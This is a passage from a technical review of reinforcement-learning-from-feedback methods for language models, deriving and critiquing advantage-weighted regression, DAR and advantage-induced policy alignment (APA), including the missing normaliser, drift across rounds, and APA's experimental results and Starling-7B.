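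Suppose the advantages follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The average of exp(A/β) is then exp(s²/(2β²)), and the average of its square is exp(2s²/β²). The effective share is therefore

exp(s²/β²) / exp(2s²/β²) = exp(−s²/β²)

The table shows the result for s = 1.

| β | Effective share | Effective samples in a batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 399 |
| 1 | 37% | 188 |
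| 0.7 | 13% | 67 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 9 |

At β = 0.5 the network mostly copies about nine responses, including their accidental features. Getting back to 188 effective samples would take a batch about 20 times as large. This may be part of why Zhu and colleagues saw AWR's loss explode at β = 0.1 and had to raise β to 1.

The usual remedy is to cap the weights. Peng and colleagues used a cap of 20 with β = 0.05, so every action with an advantage above 0.15 got the same weight. This stops any one sample from dominating, but the network no longer learns the tilted policy, because the best responses count no more than fairly good ones.

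The 2025 distillation method instead divides each weight by the sum of the weights for the same prompt. For a group containing A, A, B and C, this gives weights of 0.04, 0.04, 0.11 and 0.81 at β = 1. No weight can exceed 1, but one response can still receive most of its group's weight.

### The moving anchor

The derivation assumed that the samples came from the reference policy. Online AWR samples from the latest policy in each round, and Zhu and colleagues point out that this changes the target. The latest policy takes the place of the base policy in the formula:

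π_next(y) ∝ π_latest(y) exp(A(y)/β)

If the advantages stay fixed, k rounds multiply the tilt by k:

π_k(y) ∝ π_base(y) exp(k A(y)/β)

Running k rounds with a KL coefficient of β produces the same policy as a single round with a coefficient of β/k. This is exact for whole responses with fixed rewards, because only the average reward changes between rounds and normalisation cancels this change. It is approximate for token-level advantages, because the advantages change with the policy.

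The table follows the running example at β = 1, assuming that the network fits its target exactly in every round.

| Round | Equivalent β | A | B | C | Mean reward | Drift from base | Drift from previous round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.98 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 2.83 | 1.88 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.98 | 2.23 | 0.05 |

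The drift from the previous round shrinks as the policy comes to produce almost nothing but C, so a developer who monitors only that drift might conclude that the run is settling down. Real runs move more slowly because each round has a limited number of gradient steps, but nothing in the loss pulls the policy back towards the base. Best-of-n has the same problem when each round samples from the latest policy; for example, two exact rounds of best-of-four are equivalent to one round of best-of-sixteen.

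*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) analyses this process for a version of RWR with weights proportional to the return. It proves that if rewards are positive and each fit is exact, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the actions with the highest return. That is the right outcome for a true reward, but with a learned reward it means that the limit on drift eventually has no effect.

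Reusing old samples makes the anchor change more slowly. Peng and colleagues trained on their 50,000 most recent samples, and only about 2,000 of these were new in each round. The anchor was therefore a mixture of many past policies. Storing more samples made training more stable but slower.

Other methods add a fixed anchor. For flow-matching models, a type of generative model often used for images, *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (2025) adds a penalty on another measure of distance between distributions, to stop the model collapsing onto a few high-reward outputs. For language models, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, penalise drift from both the base policy and the latest one. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, develop the method further.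 Both papers call it DAR, and its weight for a response is

(π_base(y) / π_latest(y))^α × exp(A(y)/β)

Here α is the share of the drift penalty that applies to drift from the base policy. At α = 0 the method is online AWR. With any higher α, responses that have become much more common than under the base policy get less weight. If rewards are fixed and each fit is exact, repeated rounds converge to the tilted policy with a KL coefficient of α × β. At α = 0.1 the tilt can therefore reach at most ten times what β alone would give.

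The 2026 experiments show that the fixed anchor prevents needlessly long responses. As He and colleagues lowered α, the model's performance improved and its responses got longer. At α = 0, the responses were longer than they needed to be, and in 8% of them the model never produced the token that ends a response.

### Fixed datasets and simple code

AWR's loss needs only the samples, their weights and the current policy's log-probabilities. It has no probability ratio that could become extreme or be distorted by small differences between the generation and training software. A developer can add it to existing fine-tuning code in a few lines. DAR loses some of these benefits because its weight includes the ratio between the base policy and the latest one.

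AWR is also well suited to fixed datasets. The anchor is then the policy that generated the data, which stays fixed. If the base policy generated the responses, AWR without a cap converges to the tilted policy, given enough data and a flexible enough network. The network trains only on responses in the dataset, so it doesn't depend on a critic's estimates for unscored responses.

Peng and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, using a million recorded time steps per task. AWR matched or beat the policies that had produced the data, while PPO did poorly. But Zhu and colleagues found that offline training on a fixed set of scored dialogue responses did little to improve a language model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that the data differed too much from what the model itself would write.

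### Results with language models

In their 2025 experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on scores from a larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct. GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's responses with those of its starting model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each trained model won and its average response length in characters.

| Method | Summaries, wins | Summaries, length | Helpful dialogue, wins | Helpful dialogue, length |
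|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.9 | 146 | 72.9 | 185 |
| RLOO | 80.2 | 162 | 88.3 | 379 |
| Best-of-n fine-tuning | 98.1 | 409 | 88.3 | 502 |
| DAR | 98.3 | 250 | 92.7 | 362 |

Best-of-n fine-tuning matched DAR on summarisation, but its summaries were much longer, which He and colleagues regard as a sign of over-optimisation. DAR's summaries were also about 50% longer than RLOO's, so length may explain some of its lead over RLOO on that task, but not its lead in helpful dialogue, where DAR's responses were slightly shorter. On a third task, harmless dialogue, all four methods won between 82% and 86% of comparisons.

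The 2026 paper adds GRPO to the comparison. Averaged over the same three tasks, DAR won 92.4% of comparisons and GRPO 85.2%. About 70% of that gap comes from the summaries. He and colleagues also report that DAR gets more reward for a given amount of drift. However, their drift figure for DAR is an average that includes the distance from the latest policy, which can stay small while the policy moves far from the base. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with those for methods that measure drift only from the base policy.

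They also trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct against a 70-billion-parameter reward model fitted to human preferences, a setting closer to ordinary RLHF. The gains were much smaller. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 graded out of 10, the starting model scored 8.33, compared with 8.38 after best-of-n fine-tuning, 8.41 after RLOO, 8.43 after GRPO and 8.54 after DAR. DAR's answers were also shorter than those from RLOO and GRPO. In the 2025 version of this test, DAR's lead over RLOO (8.53 to 8.50) was smaller than the variation between runs.

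The weighting itself seems to improve stability. When He and colleagues kept both anchors but replaced weighted imitation with a standard policy-gradient update, the reward collapsed during training. A version of PPO with both anchors varied much more across random seeds.

DAR's success is weaker evidence for exponential weighting, because at its best settings the method comes close to plain fine-tuning on the better half of the samples. DAR scales advantages to a standard deviation of 1, and it worked best with β = 0.05 and weights capped at 20. Ignoring the factor for drift, a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap, while one equally far below average has a weight of 0.05. If advantages are normally distributed, 44% of responses have the maximum weight and most of the others have almost none.

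## How advantage-induced policy alignment works

DAR adds a penalty tied to the base policy, which stops AWR's drift from growing with each round. Advantage-induced policy alignment (APA) is an earlier, simpler way to limit this drift. It uses the base policy as its only anchor and replaces weighted imitation with a squared error.

### From the target to the loss

Zhu and colleagues treat each next token, a, as a separate choice given the text so far, s. Their target is the token-level tilted policy, with advantages A(s, a) estimated for the policy from the previous round, which is the sampler:

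π_tilt(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(A(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

Taking logarithms gives

log π_tilt(a|s) = log π_ref(a|s) + A(s, a)/β − log Z(s)

APA squares the gap between the network's log-probability and this one:

( log π(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s) − A(s, a)/β + log Z(s) )²

Zhu and colleagues avoid estimating Z(s) by setting it to 1, so log Z(s) disappears. Averaging over the tokens that the sampler generated gives the loss:

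L_APA = average of ( log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) − A(s, a)/β )²

The loss is zero when every sampled token's log-ratio equals its advantage divided by β. At β = 1, a token with an advantage of 0.5 should become 1.65 times as likely as under the base policy, and a token with an advantage of −0.5 should become 0.61 times as likely.

### The training loop

In their dialogue experiments, Zhu and colleagues repeated these steps:

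1. The current policy generates 64 responses to randomly chosen prompts, each at most 128 tokens long.
2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. The critic predicts the reward from every point in each response. GAE combines the scores and predictions into one advantage per token, as in PPO.
4. The base policy computes its own log-probability for every generated token.
5. The learner makes two passes over the batch, minimising the APA loss for the policy and a squared error for the critic.
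6. The updated policy becomes the sampler for the next round. The base policy remains the reference.

At each token, the critic is trained to predict its old prediction plus the estimated advantage. In the earlier GAE example with λ = 1, the target at the start of response C is therefore 0.7 + 2.3 = 3, the reward that C received.

APA has no probability ratio, clip range or adaptive controller. It also doesn't subtract a KL penalty from the reward, because the loss already contains the log-ratio to the base policy. It still needs the same four networks as PPO. The code that Zhu and colleagues released puts the reference model, the reward model and the critic on three separate GPUs.

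### A fixed anchor and a brake on each token

In the running example at β = 1, drift under online AWR grew from 0.70 nats after one round to 2.23 after three because the anchor moved. With APA's fixed anchor and the same whole-response rewards, the target would be the same in every round, so drift would stay at 0.70 nats. In practice, APA's target changes between rounds because it uses the latest policy's advantages, but the tilt doesn't accumulate.

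The squared error also limits how far each token's probability moves. In a plain policy gradient, a token with a positive advantage gets the same push however probable it already is. In APA, the push shrinks as the log-ratio approaches A/β and reverses if the log-ratio exceeds it. In the earlier example, a token with advantage +2 jumped from 0.10 to 0.50, and PPO's clip did nothing to undo the jump. If the base policy also gave that token 0.10, APA's target at β = 2 is 0.10 × e, or about 0.27, so the loss pushes the probability back down.

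The loss can limit a token's probability only if the target probability is below 1. The target exceeds 1 when the token's advantage is more than β × log(1/π_ref), and the loss then keeps pushing the probability up however high it gets. For a token with π_ref = 0.5, this threshold is 0.69 at β = 1 but only 0.07 at β = 0.1.

### Is the normaliser close to 1?

Zhu and colleagues justify Z ≈ 1 with a first-order expansion. If A/β is small, exp(A/β) is about 1 + A/β, so Z is about 1 plus the average of A/β under the base policy. Advantages average to zero under the sampler, so this average is close to zero while the sampler is still close to the base policy.

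The next term in the expansion is the average of A²/(2β²). If the advantages at some point in the text have a standard deviation of s, then Z ≈ 1 + s²/(2β²), so Z is within 5% of 1 only if s is below about 0.32β. Zhu and colleagues used β = 0.1 in nearly all their experiments, so s must be below about 0.03 points of reward.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment" argues that A/β is small compared with |log π_ref|, which is large for most of a 50,000-token vocabulary. But the expansion exp(A/β) ≈ 1 + A/β requires A/β to be small compared with 1. For a token with a base probability of 0.00001, |log π_ref| is 11.5. An A/β of 2 is well below that, but the expansion gives 3 when exp(2) is 7.4.

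Suppose there are two possible tokens, each with a base probability of 0.5, and their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. The table compares the unnormalised target with the tilted policy. The last column shows the policy that minimises the APA loss when each token makes up half the training samples, as it would in a large first batch.

| β | Z | Unnormalised target, good token | Unnormalised target, bad token | Tilted policy, bad token | Minimiser of APA loss, bad token |
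|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 6.13 | 6.09 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.038 |
| 0.1 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 0.0034 | 0.00005 | 0.0033 |

At β = 1 the approximation does little harm. At β = 0.1 the target "probability" for the good token is 74, which no policy can reach. The policy that minimises the loss then gives the bad token about 70 times the probability that the tilted policy gives it. Most tokens in a real response affect the reward much less than these two do, so Z is probably closer to 1 at a typical token. Z is furthest from 1 at the tokens that decide the reward, where training has to change the policy most.

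Zhu and colleagues also argue that the policy was changing too slowly for the normaliser to matter, because they saw the loss fall very slowly at their small learning rate. But an unreachable target could also make the loss fall slowly. In the two-token example at β = 0.1, the loss starts at 25 and can't fall below 9.3. In a review of the paper, the German organisation appliedAI also doubts the approximation at β = 0.1 and concludes that the real justification is that the algorithm works.

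The derivation of AWR also drops Z, and appliedAI reports that its authors have privately acknowledged the slip. The omission does less harm in AWR because Z scales the weights of all the tokens at one point in the text equally. Dropping it changes how much that point counts in training but not the target at that point. In APA, Z is inside the square, so dropping it shifts the target.

### Why the error cancels on fresh samples

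The gradient of the APA loss for one sampled token is

2 × ( log(π/π_ref) − A/β ) × ∇log π

If the current policy generated the samples, the average of ∇log π is zero, because it equals the gradient of the sum of the probabilities, and that sum is always 1. Adding log Z, or any other constant, inside the bracket therefore does not change the average gradient.

The two remaining terms have familiar meanings. The average of the log-ratio times ∇log π is the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref), and the average of A times ∇log π is the gradient of the average advantage. So

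average gradient of L_APA = −(2/β) × ∇( average advantage − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) )

On fresh samples, the average APA step therefore equals a policy-gradient step on the KL-penalised objective for that token, apart from a factor of 2/β. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, largely cancel this factor.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, prove the part of this identity that concerns drift. Half the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of KL divergence, but differentiating it gives the right gradient on average. Differentiating the plain log-ratio, which is an unbiased estimate, gives an average gradient of zero and so doesn't restrain drift. They found this kind of mistake in the losses of several open-source projects.

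Leaving out Z can even reduce noise. In the two-token example with β = 0.1, the bracket at the start of training is −5 for the good token and 5 for the bad one, so sampling either one produces the same change in their relative probabilities. With the exact normaliser, the brackets would be −0.7 and 9.3, and the update would depend heavily on how many of each token the batch contained.

### What changes when samples are reused

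Only the first gradient step after sampling uses samples from the current policy. With 64 responses, two passes over them and the batch sizes Zhu and colleagues list, a round has up to 16 steps for their 125-million-parameter model, 64 for the 1-billion model and 128 for the 6-billion model.

After the first step, the policy differs from the sampler, which introduces two errors. The first would occur even with the exact normaliser. Zhang shows that the gradient of the KL-penalised objective multiplies each sample's term by the ratio π/π_old, but the squared loss omits this ratio. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also finds that the squared estimator's KL gradient is biased on samples from an older policy, though usually less than those of two common alternatives. This error changes the path training takes. If the network can represent the tilted policy and the samples cover every token,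 the exact squared loss still has its minimum at that policy.

The missing normaliser moves the minimum itself. Write g for the correct gap, log π − log π_tilt. APA squares g − log Z, which expands to g² − 2g log Z + (log Z)². The average of g over the sampler's tokens is −KL(π_old ‖ π) plus a constant, so at each point in the text

L_APA = exact squared loss + 2 log Z × KL(π_old ‖ π) + constant

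Dropping Z where it is above 1 therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the sampler. In the two-token example at β = 0.1, the penalty's coefficient is 8.6, which is why the minimiser stops at 0.0033. The penalty slows the policy's movement in each round but doesn't determine the final result, because the next round draws new samples and the policy can move further.

Z can fall below 1 during training. If the advantages are exact and the sampler has reached the tilted policy, averaging the log-ratio equation over the sampler's tokens gives log Z = −KL(π_tilt ‖ π_ref). In the running example at β = 1, Z for the first token starts at 1.26 and falls to 0.82 if training raises the probability of "Yes" to its target of 0.80 and changes nothing else.

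When Z is below 1, the extra term changes sign, so it falls as the policy moves away from the sampler. For small moves, the exact squared loss is about 2 × KL(π_old ‖ π), which outweighs the extra term as long as drift at that token is below 1 nat. If drift is above 1 nat, small moves in any direction lower the APA loss on reused samples, even though the policy is already at its target. This could make training unstable at the tokens where the policy has changed most. Zhu and colleagues don't report values of Z, so it is unclear how often drift exceeded 1 nat in their runs.

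### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 of the APA paper has two parts. The first assumes that the network can represent the tilted policy exactly and that the advantages are fixed. Any policy that minimises the average APA loss then matches the tilted policy on every token that the sampler could generate.

The second part bounds the loss after training on n samples. It assumes that

- every token has a probability of at least B₁ under both the base policy and the trained one;
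- no advantage exceeds B₂ in size;
- log π changes by at most L times the distance that the parameters move, and all the parameters lie within a ball of radius 1.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss of the policy that fits the samples best is then at most

C L (B₂ − log B₁)² √( d log(nL/δ) / n )

where d is the number of parameters and C is a constant. (The proof has B₂/β where the theorem has B₂, which matters when β is 0.1.) The bound tells a developer little about a real run. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, B₁ is at most 1/50,000, so the squared factor is at least 117. A language model also usually has far more trainable parameters than one round has tokens, which makes the square root large as well.

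The first part has a more basic problem, because its proof requires Z to be exactly 1. The proof substitutes the tilted policy into the APA loss and sets the result to zero. But the quantity inside the square is then −log Z, so the loss is the average of (log Z)².

In the first round, the sampler is the base policy, under which exact advantages average to zero. Because the exponential function is convex, Z, the average of exp(A/β), is at least exp(0) = 1, and it equals 1 only if every advantage is zero. Wherever the choice of token matters, Z is therefore above 1 and the proof fails. The two-token example is a counterexample to the theorem as stated.

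The gradient identity supports a weaker guarantee that doesn't need Z = 1. If the advantages are fixed and every step uses fresh samples, the average APA gradient is the gradient of the KL-penalised objective at each point in the text. The tilted policy maximises that objective. Zhu and colleagues' runs don't meet those conditions, because they reuse samples and re-estimate the advantages in every round.

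### Reading the loss as a divergence

Zhu and colleagues also interpret the loss as a measure of distance from the target. When the sampler is close to the current policy, the loss is approximately

d(π, π_tilt) = Σ π(a) × ( log(π(a) / π_tilt(a)) )²

if Z is 1. KL divergence averages the log-ratio, while d averages its square. They describe d as an f-divergence, a standard family of distance measures, and argue that it is always an upper bound on KL divergence.

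The bound should be corrected to KL ≤ √d, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which the paper uses, gives KL² ≤ d. For example, if the target gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and the policy always chooses it, the KL divergence is log(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22, but d is only about 0.05. The corrected bound is still useful, since reducing d to 0.01 guarantees a KL divergence from the target of at most 0.1 nats. d isn't an f-divergence in the usual sense, because the function that defines it, x log² x, is not convex for x below 1/e (about 0.37). However, d is never negative, and it is zero only when the policies match.

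The approximation does not show that, within a round, APA strongly penalises eliminating tokens that the sampler used. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.14 under both the sampler and the target, but training has cut it to 0.001. The token adds only 0.02 to d, which weights it by its new probability, but it adds 3.4 to the loss on the sampler's tokens, where it still makes up 14% of the data. This penalty should help to preserve variety, though it weakens over later rounds if the token becomes rare in the samples.

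### The missing cost of later drift

Repeated rounds of APA don't generally reach the optimum of the whole-response objective J, even with an exact normaliser, unlimited samples and a perfect critic, because each token's target accounts for the reward from later tokens but not for the drift needed to obtain it.

In the running example at β = 1, the first round leaves the policy favouring C after "Yes", which raises the value there from 1.4 to 2.30. The second round then raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.91, and later rounds change nothing. The final probabilities of A, B and C are 0.09, 0.32 and 0.59, compared with 0.14, 0.30 and 0.56 for the response-level tilted policy. The value of 2.30 depends on 0.47 nats of drift at the second token. Subtracting the penalty for that drift gives the soft value, 1.82.

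The loss in J is small here, but it can be large when a high reward depends on an unlikely continuation. Suppose the base policy chooses between tokens X and Y with equal probability. Y always leads to a reward of 2. After X, the base policy has a 1% chance of producing a response worth 5 and otherwise earns 0. At β = 1, tilting the second step raises that 1% to 60%, so the value after X becomes 3.0, and APA ends up choosing X 73% of the time. But that tilt adds 2.1 nats of drift, and subtracting the drift penalty leaves X worth 0.9. The optimal policy chooses X 25% of the time and has a J of 1.60. APA's final policy has a J of 1.09, barely above the untrained base policy's 1.03. This bias may be especially harmful with a learned reward, because the reward model has had little training on responses that the base policy rarely produces.

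PPO avoids this problem by subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before estimating advantages, so each token's advantage includes the expected penalty for later drift. GRPO has the same problem as APA because it puts a per-token penalty in the loss.

*Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) identifies the advantage that would make APA's equation correct. This "soft" advantage subtracts the penalty for later drift. The paper proves that a policy's log-ratios equal its own soft advantages divided by β at every token if and only if the policy is optimal. No normaliser is then needed. In the running example, the optimal policy's soft advantages are 0.54 for "Yes" and −1.28 for "No". Multiplying each base probability of 0.5 by the exponential of its soft advantage gives 0.86 and 0.14, which sum to 1.

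Per-token gradients ignore later drift, and whether this matters in practice seems to depend on the task. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. Gradients that included later drift reduced the divergence faster than per-token gradients did. The two models started far apart, so there was a lot of later drift.

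Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, found the opposite when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, which penalises drift over the whole response, averaged 10.6% across seven sets of questions. GRPO averaged 31.2%, and 34.8% when its per-token penalty measured drift from a moving average of the policy, as WARP's does. WARP and GRPO are different algorithms, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap. Zhang and Ba recommend per-token penalties for reasoning and search because the responses are long and the rewards reliable. Learned rewards are less reliable, so the result is weaker evidence for using APA's per-token penalty with them.

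## How APA performed against PPO and weighted regression

APA's loss leaves out the normaliser and doesn't account for later drift, but either flaw might matter little in a real run. Zhu and colleagues tested APA against PPO and AWR in 2023, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. APA usually reached a higher reward with a similar amount of drift. But nearly all of this evidence comes from the reward model the policies were trained against, and the PPO baseline used a software library's default settings.

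### Models, data and settings

Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, in which people chose the better of two responses to each prompt. Zhu and colleagues started with three Pythia models, with 125 million, 1 billion and 6 billion parameters, and trained them further after supervised fine-tuning. The reward model, which was based on GPT-J and had 6 billion parameters, was trained on the same dataset. Other experiments used TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, and questions and answers from StackExchange.

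On HH, all three methods used the sampling routine already described for APA, with 64 short responses per round. Training changed only the last two layers of the network and ran for 20,000 steps. If a step means one gradient update at the listed batch size, a run used about 80,000 responses for the smallest model and 10,000 for the 6-billion-parameter model. Ziegler and colleagues' PPO runs used about two million responses.

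The KL coefficient (β) was 0.1 for APA and 1 for AWR. PPO used the adaptive controller and the default settings of trlX, an open-source training library. Those defaults follow Schulman and colleagues' suggestions. The main change was to make the critic a separate network instead of an extra output on the policy.

| Data | Policies | Random seeds | β for APA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Pythia 125M, 1B and 6B | 3 | 0.1 | APA reached the highest reward at every size |
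| TL;DR | GPT-Neo 2.7B and a 6B model | 2 | 0.1 | APA learned from fewer samples than PPO and drifted less |
| HH | Dolly 7B | 2 | 1 | APA improved the model and PPO did not |

### Reward for a given amount of drift

On HH, APA's drift was similar to or lower than that of PPO and AWR, except that the 6-billion-parameter model drifted slightly less under PPO. For the two smaller models, APA therefore got more reward without drifting further. The 6B result is harder to interpret because a policy that drifts further normally gets more reward, so APA and PPO could have been at different points on the same trade-off. Running each method at several values of β would show whether they were.

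The StackExchange experiment comes closer to a fair comparison, because Zhu and colleagues adjusted the settings so that APA and PPO drifted by similar amounts. APA still earned more reward. They also trained LoRA adapters (small matrices added to a frozen network) instead of the last two layers, at 20 times the learning rate of the 6B runs on HH. APA's lead therefore doesn't seem to depend on one way of updating the network.

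AWR did worse than APA on HH, and on Dolly its reward fell immediately. Zhu and colleagues blame its moving anchor. Its higher β probably doesn't explain the result, since ten rounds at β = 1 can tilt the policy about as far as one at β = 0.1. But the AWR loss they give has no cap on the weights. Peng and colleagues capped theirs at 20, and a cap might have prevented the explosion that ruled out β = 0.1. The experiments are therefore better evidence against uncapped AWR than against weighted imitation in general.

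### Why PPO's reward fell in mid-run

PPO's reward sometimes dropped sharply partway through training, after the policy had moved far from the base policy. The drops were worst on small models. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models were more stable because they used smaller batches or could earn more reward with less drift. The learning rate may also be a reason, since it was eight times higher for the 125-million-parameter model than for the other two. The experiments can't separate these possible causes.

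To investigate the drops, Zhu and colleagues ran PPO on the 125-million-parameter model once with the adaptive controller and once with no KL penalty, using one seed. With the controller, the reward rose and then began to fall. They attribute the fall to drift growing so large that the penalty outweighed the reward.

A controller can cause this by raising β. The run started with β = 0.05, at which 20 nats of drift subtracts 1 point from the reward. If drift stays far above its target, the controller that Ziegler and colleagues describe can double β every 35 batches. After 105 batches, the penalty for the same drift would be 8 points, and the policy might do better overall by moving back towards the base policy, even if that lowered its score. The score would then fall because the objective had changed, not because the algorithm had failed to optimise it.

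Without a penalty, PPO ended with a higher reward than APA but drifted much more. APA's advantage was that it needed little drift to raise the reward. Zhu and colleagues attribute PPO's instability to the controller, although they also mention seeing instability without it.

The experiments did not include PPO with a fixed, non-zero β, the setting APA uses. On fresh samples, the average APA step is a policy-gradient step on a KL-penalised objective, so PPO with a fixed penalty might have behaved much more like APA. The two methods differ more when they reuse samples, and these runs reused them heavily, so APA's lead could be smaller in runs that take only one or two gradient steps per batch.

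### How much one coefficient controls

Zhu and colleagues tested how well β, APA's main setting, controls drift by comparing β = 0.1 with β = 1 on the 125-million-parameter model. With the lower value, the policy drifted further and settled at a higher reward. A KL coefficient should have this effect, but the test covered only two values and one seed.

The Dolly experiment shows that a developer can't simply reuse the same β for another model. Zhu and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 1 to stabilise training, even though the data were again from HH. The missing normaliser may explain why. At β = 0.1, even a small advantage can give a token a target probability above 1, which the model can't match, and raising β would have brought many more targets down to 1 or below. This is a guess, because Zhu and colleagues don't report the size of Dolly's advantages.

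The change also makes PPO's failure on Dolly less informative. Zhu and colleagues adjusted APA's coefficient for this model but otherwise followed trlX's defaults. PPO might also have improved the model with some tuning.

### Failure on a fixed dataset

APA did badly when the policy learned from responses it had not written. Zhu and colleagues scored all the responses in the HH dataset with the reward model and trained the 125-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models on them, using one seed. They compared APA with AWR and with implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), a method designed for fixed datasets. AWR did better than ILQL, and APA's performance dropped so much that they concluded it "cannot be directly adapted to the offline case".

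They attribute the drop to a mismatch between the dataset's text and the text the trained policy produces. But AWR trains on the same dataset, so the mismatch alone can't explain why APA did worse.

Part of the difference probably comes from how each loss treats bad tokens. Suppose the dataset contains one continuation of a passage, and its next token has an advantage of −0.2. At β = 0.1, APA's target for that token is exp(−2), or 14%, of its base probability. The loss doesn't specify which tokens should receive the other 86%, so some of it may go to worse ones. In online training, the policy would soon sample those tokens and the loss would push them down, but a fixed dataset doesn't provide this correction. AWR's weights are always positive, so it only moves probability towards tokens that appear in the data.

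Omitting the normaliser may contribute too. The resulting errors cancel on average when the current policy generated the samples, but not when the dataset comes from another source. The original APA loss is therefore a poor choice for developers who have only a fixed set of scored responses.

### Whether the responses got better

The abstract of the APA paper describes the evaluator as "a separate reward model", but according to the captions for the reward curves, the scores came from "the same reward model". "Separate" may only mean that the evaluator is a different network from the policy. The curves therefore show proxy reward. They can show that one method optimises the score faster than another, but they would also rise if a policy were over-optimising.

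This matters most for the PPO run without a penalty, which had the highest reward and by far the most drift. Its responses might have been the best or the worst of the group, and we can't tell which from the reward model's scores.

In the only independent check, GPT-4 compared the responses and preferred APA's to those of both PPO and the supervised model that training started from. This is the best evidence that APA improved the responses as well as their scores. However, it still relies on an AI model's judgment, and it doesn't show whether quality had peaked earlier in training.

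Zhu and colleagues also credit APA with preventing collapse to deterministic output, but they infer this from drift and don't measure how varied the responses are. Low drift limits how much variety a policy can lose, but only loosely. In the running example, a policy that always gives response A has drifted by just 0.69 nats.

PPO with library defaults was also fairly easy to beat, and RLOO later beat a PPO baseline by a wide margin too. Zhu and colleagues couldn't compare APA with GRPO or with that version of RLOO, which appeared only in 2024. Their results give a developer some reason to prefer APA to untuned PPO, but not to the simpler methods that have since become common.

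### Starling-7B and its successor

APA's best-known use was in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, an open chat model that Zhu, Frick and colleagues released in November 2023. They trained it from Openchat 3.5, which is based on Mistral 7B, using APA and a new reward model. They trained the reward model on Nectar, a dataset of responses that GPT-4 had ranked. Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao worked on both Starling and the original APA paper.

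| Test | Openchat 3.5 | Starling-7B-alpha |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.81 | 8.09 |
| AlpacaEval | 88.51 | 91.99 |
| MMLU | 64.3 | 63.9 |

At the time, Starling scored higher on MT-Bench than every other model except GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. This shows that APA could produce a competitive 7-billion-parameter model as part of a full training pipeline. But GPT-4 both ranked the training data and graded MT-Bench, so part of the gain may come from learning to give answers that GPT-4 rates highly. Starling's score fell slightly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that doesn't depend on a judge's ratings. The drop is not a serious weakness, because the training aimed to improve helpfulness and harmlessness, not factual knowledge.

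Starling also can't show how much of the gain came from APA, because the developers list no PPO or DPO model trained from the same starting point on the same data. The DPO models in their comparison were trained on different data, and some had a different base model.

The successor, released in March 2024, went back to PPO. Zhu, Frick and colleagues report in *Starling-LM-7B-beta* that it scored 8.12 on MT-Bench, only 0.03 points more than the APA model. They also switched to a newer version of Openchat and a much larger reward model, *Starling-RM-34B*, so we can't tell from the scores which optimiser was better. All five developers of the first Starling worked on the second, and they don't explain why they returned to PPO. Their choice suggests that APA's advantage over PPO was not decisive for them, though they may have had practical reasons for switching, such as better software support.

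There appears to be no large independent replication of the comparison between APA and PPO. Zhu and colleagues released code for repeating it, with instructions for the HH, TL;DR and offline experiments, but they describe the code as "only for a preliminary illustration" of how the algorithms differ. The instructions don't cover StackExchange, the experiment that matched the two methods' drift.

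## Later squared-error objectives and how they handle the normaliser

APA squares the gap between a token's log-ratio and its target, with the normaliser Z set to 1. Later methods keep the squared error but handle Z differently. Most of them also treat a whole response as a single choice, which removes the need for a critic.

The losses are easier to compare if we write R(y) for a response's score minus the charge for its drift:

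R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Under the tilted policy, R(y) equals β log Z for every response. In the running example at β = 1, that policy's log-ratios are −1.28 for A, −0.28 for B and 1.72 for C. Subtracting them from the scores of 0, 1 and 3 gives 1.28 each time. The losses therefore push R(y) towards a constant c for each prompt:

L = average of ( R(y) − c )²

The exact constant is β log Z, which is also the highest J any policy can reach on that prompt. Several papers call it the optimal value, V*.

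Some methods fix c in advance, as APA does. Zhang lists two. SPPO uses a response's win rate as its score and sets c to 1/2, while GPO uses a more general preference score and sets c to 0. A policy wins half of its comparisons against itself, so 1/2 is at least the right average win rate.

### Pairs and groups of responses

REBEL takes two responses to the same prompt and penalises the difference between them:

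L_REBEL = average of ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) )²

Both responses have the same c, so it cancels. At β = 1, the loss is minimised when C's log-ratio exceeds B's by 2, the difference between their scores, whatever Z is. IPO, a method for preference pairs, also applies a squared error to the difference of log-ratios, but with a fixed target. REBEL measures drift from the latest policy rather than the base policy, so drift from the base can build up over rounds, as it does in online AWR.

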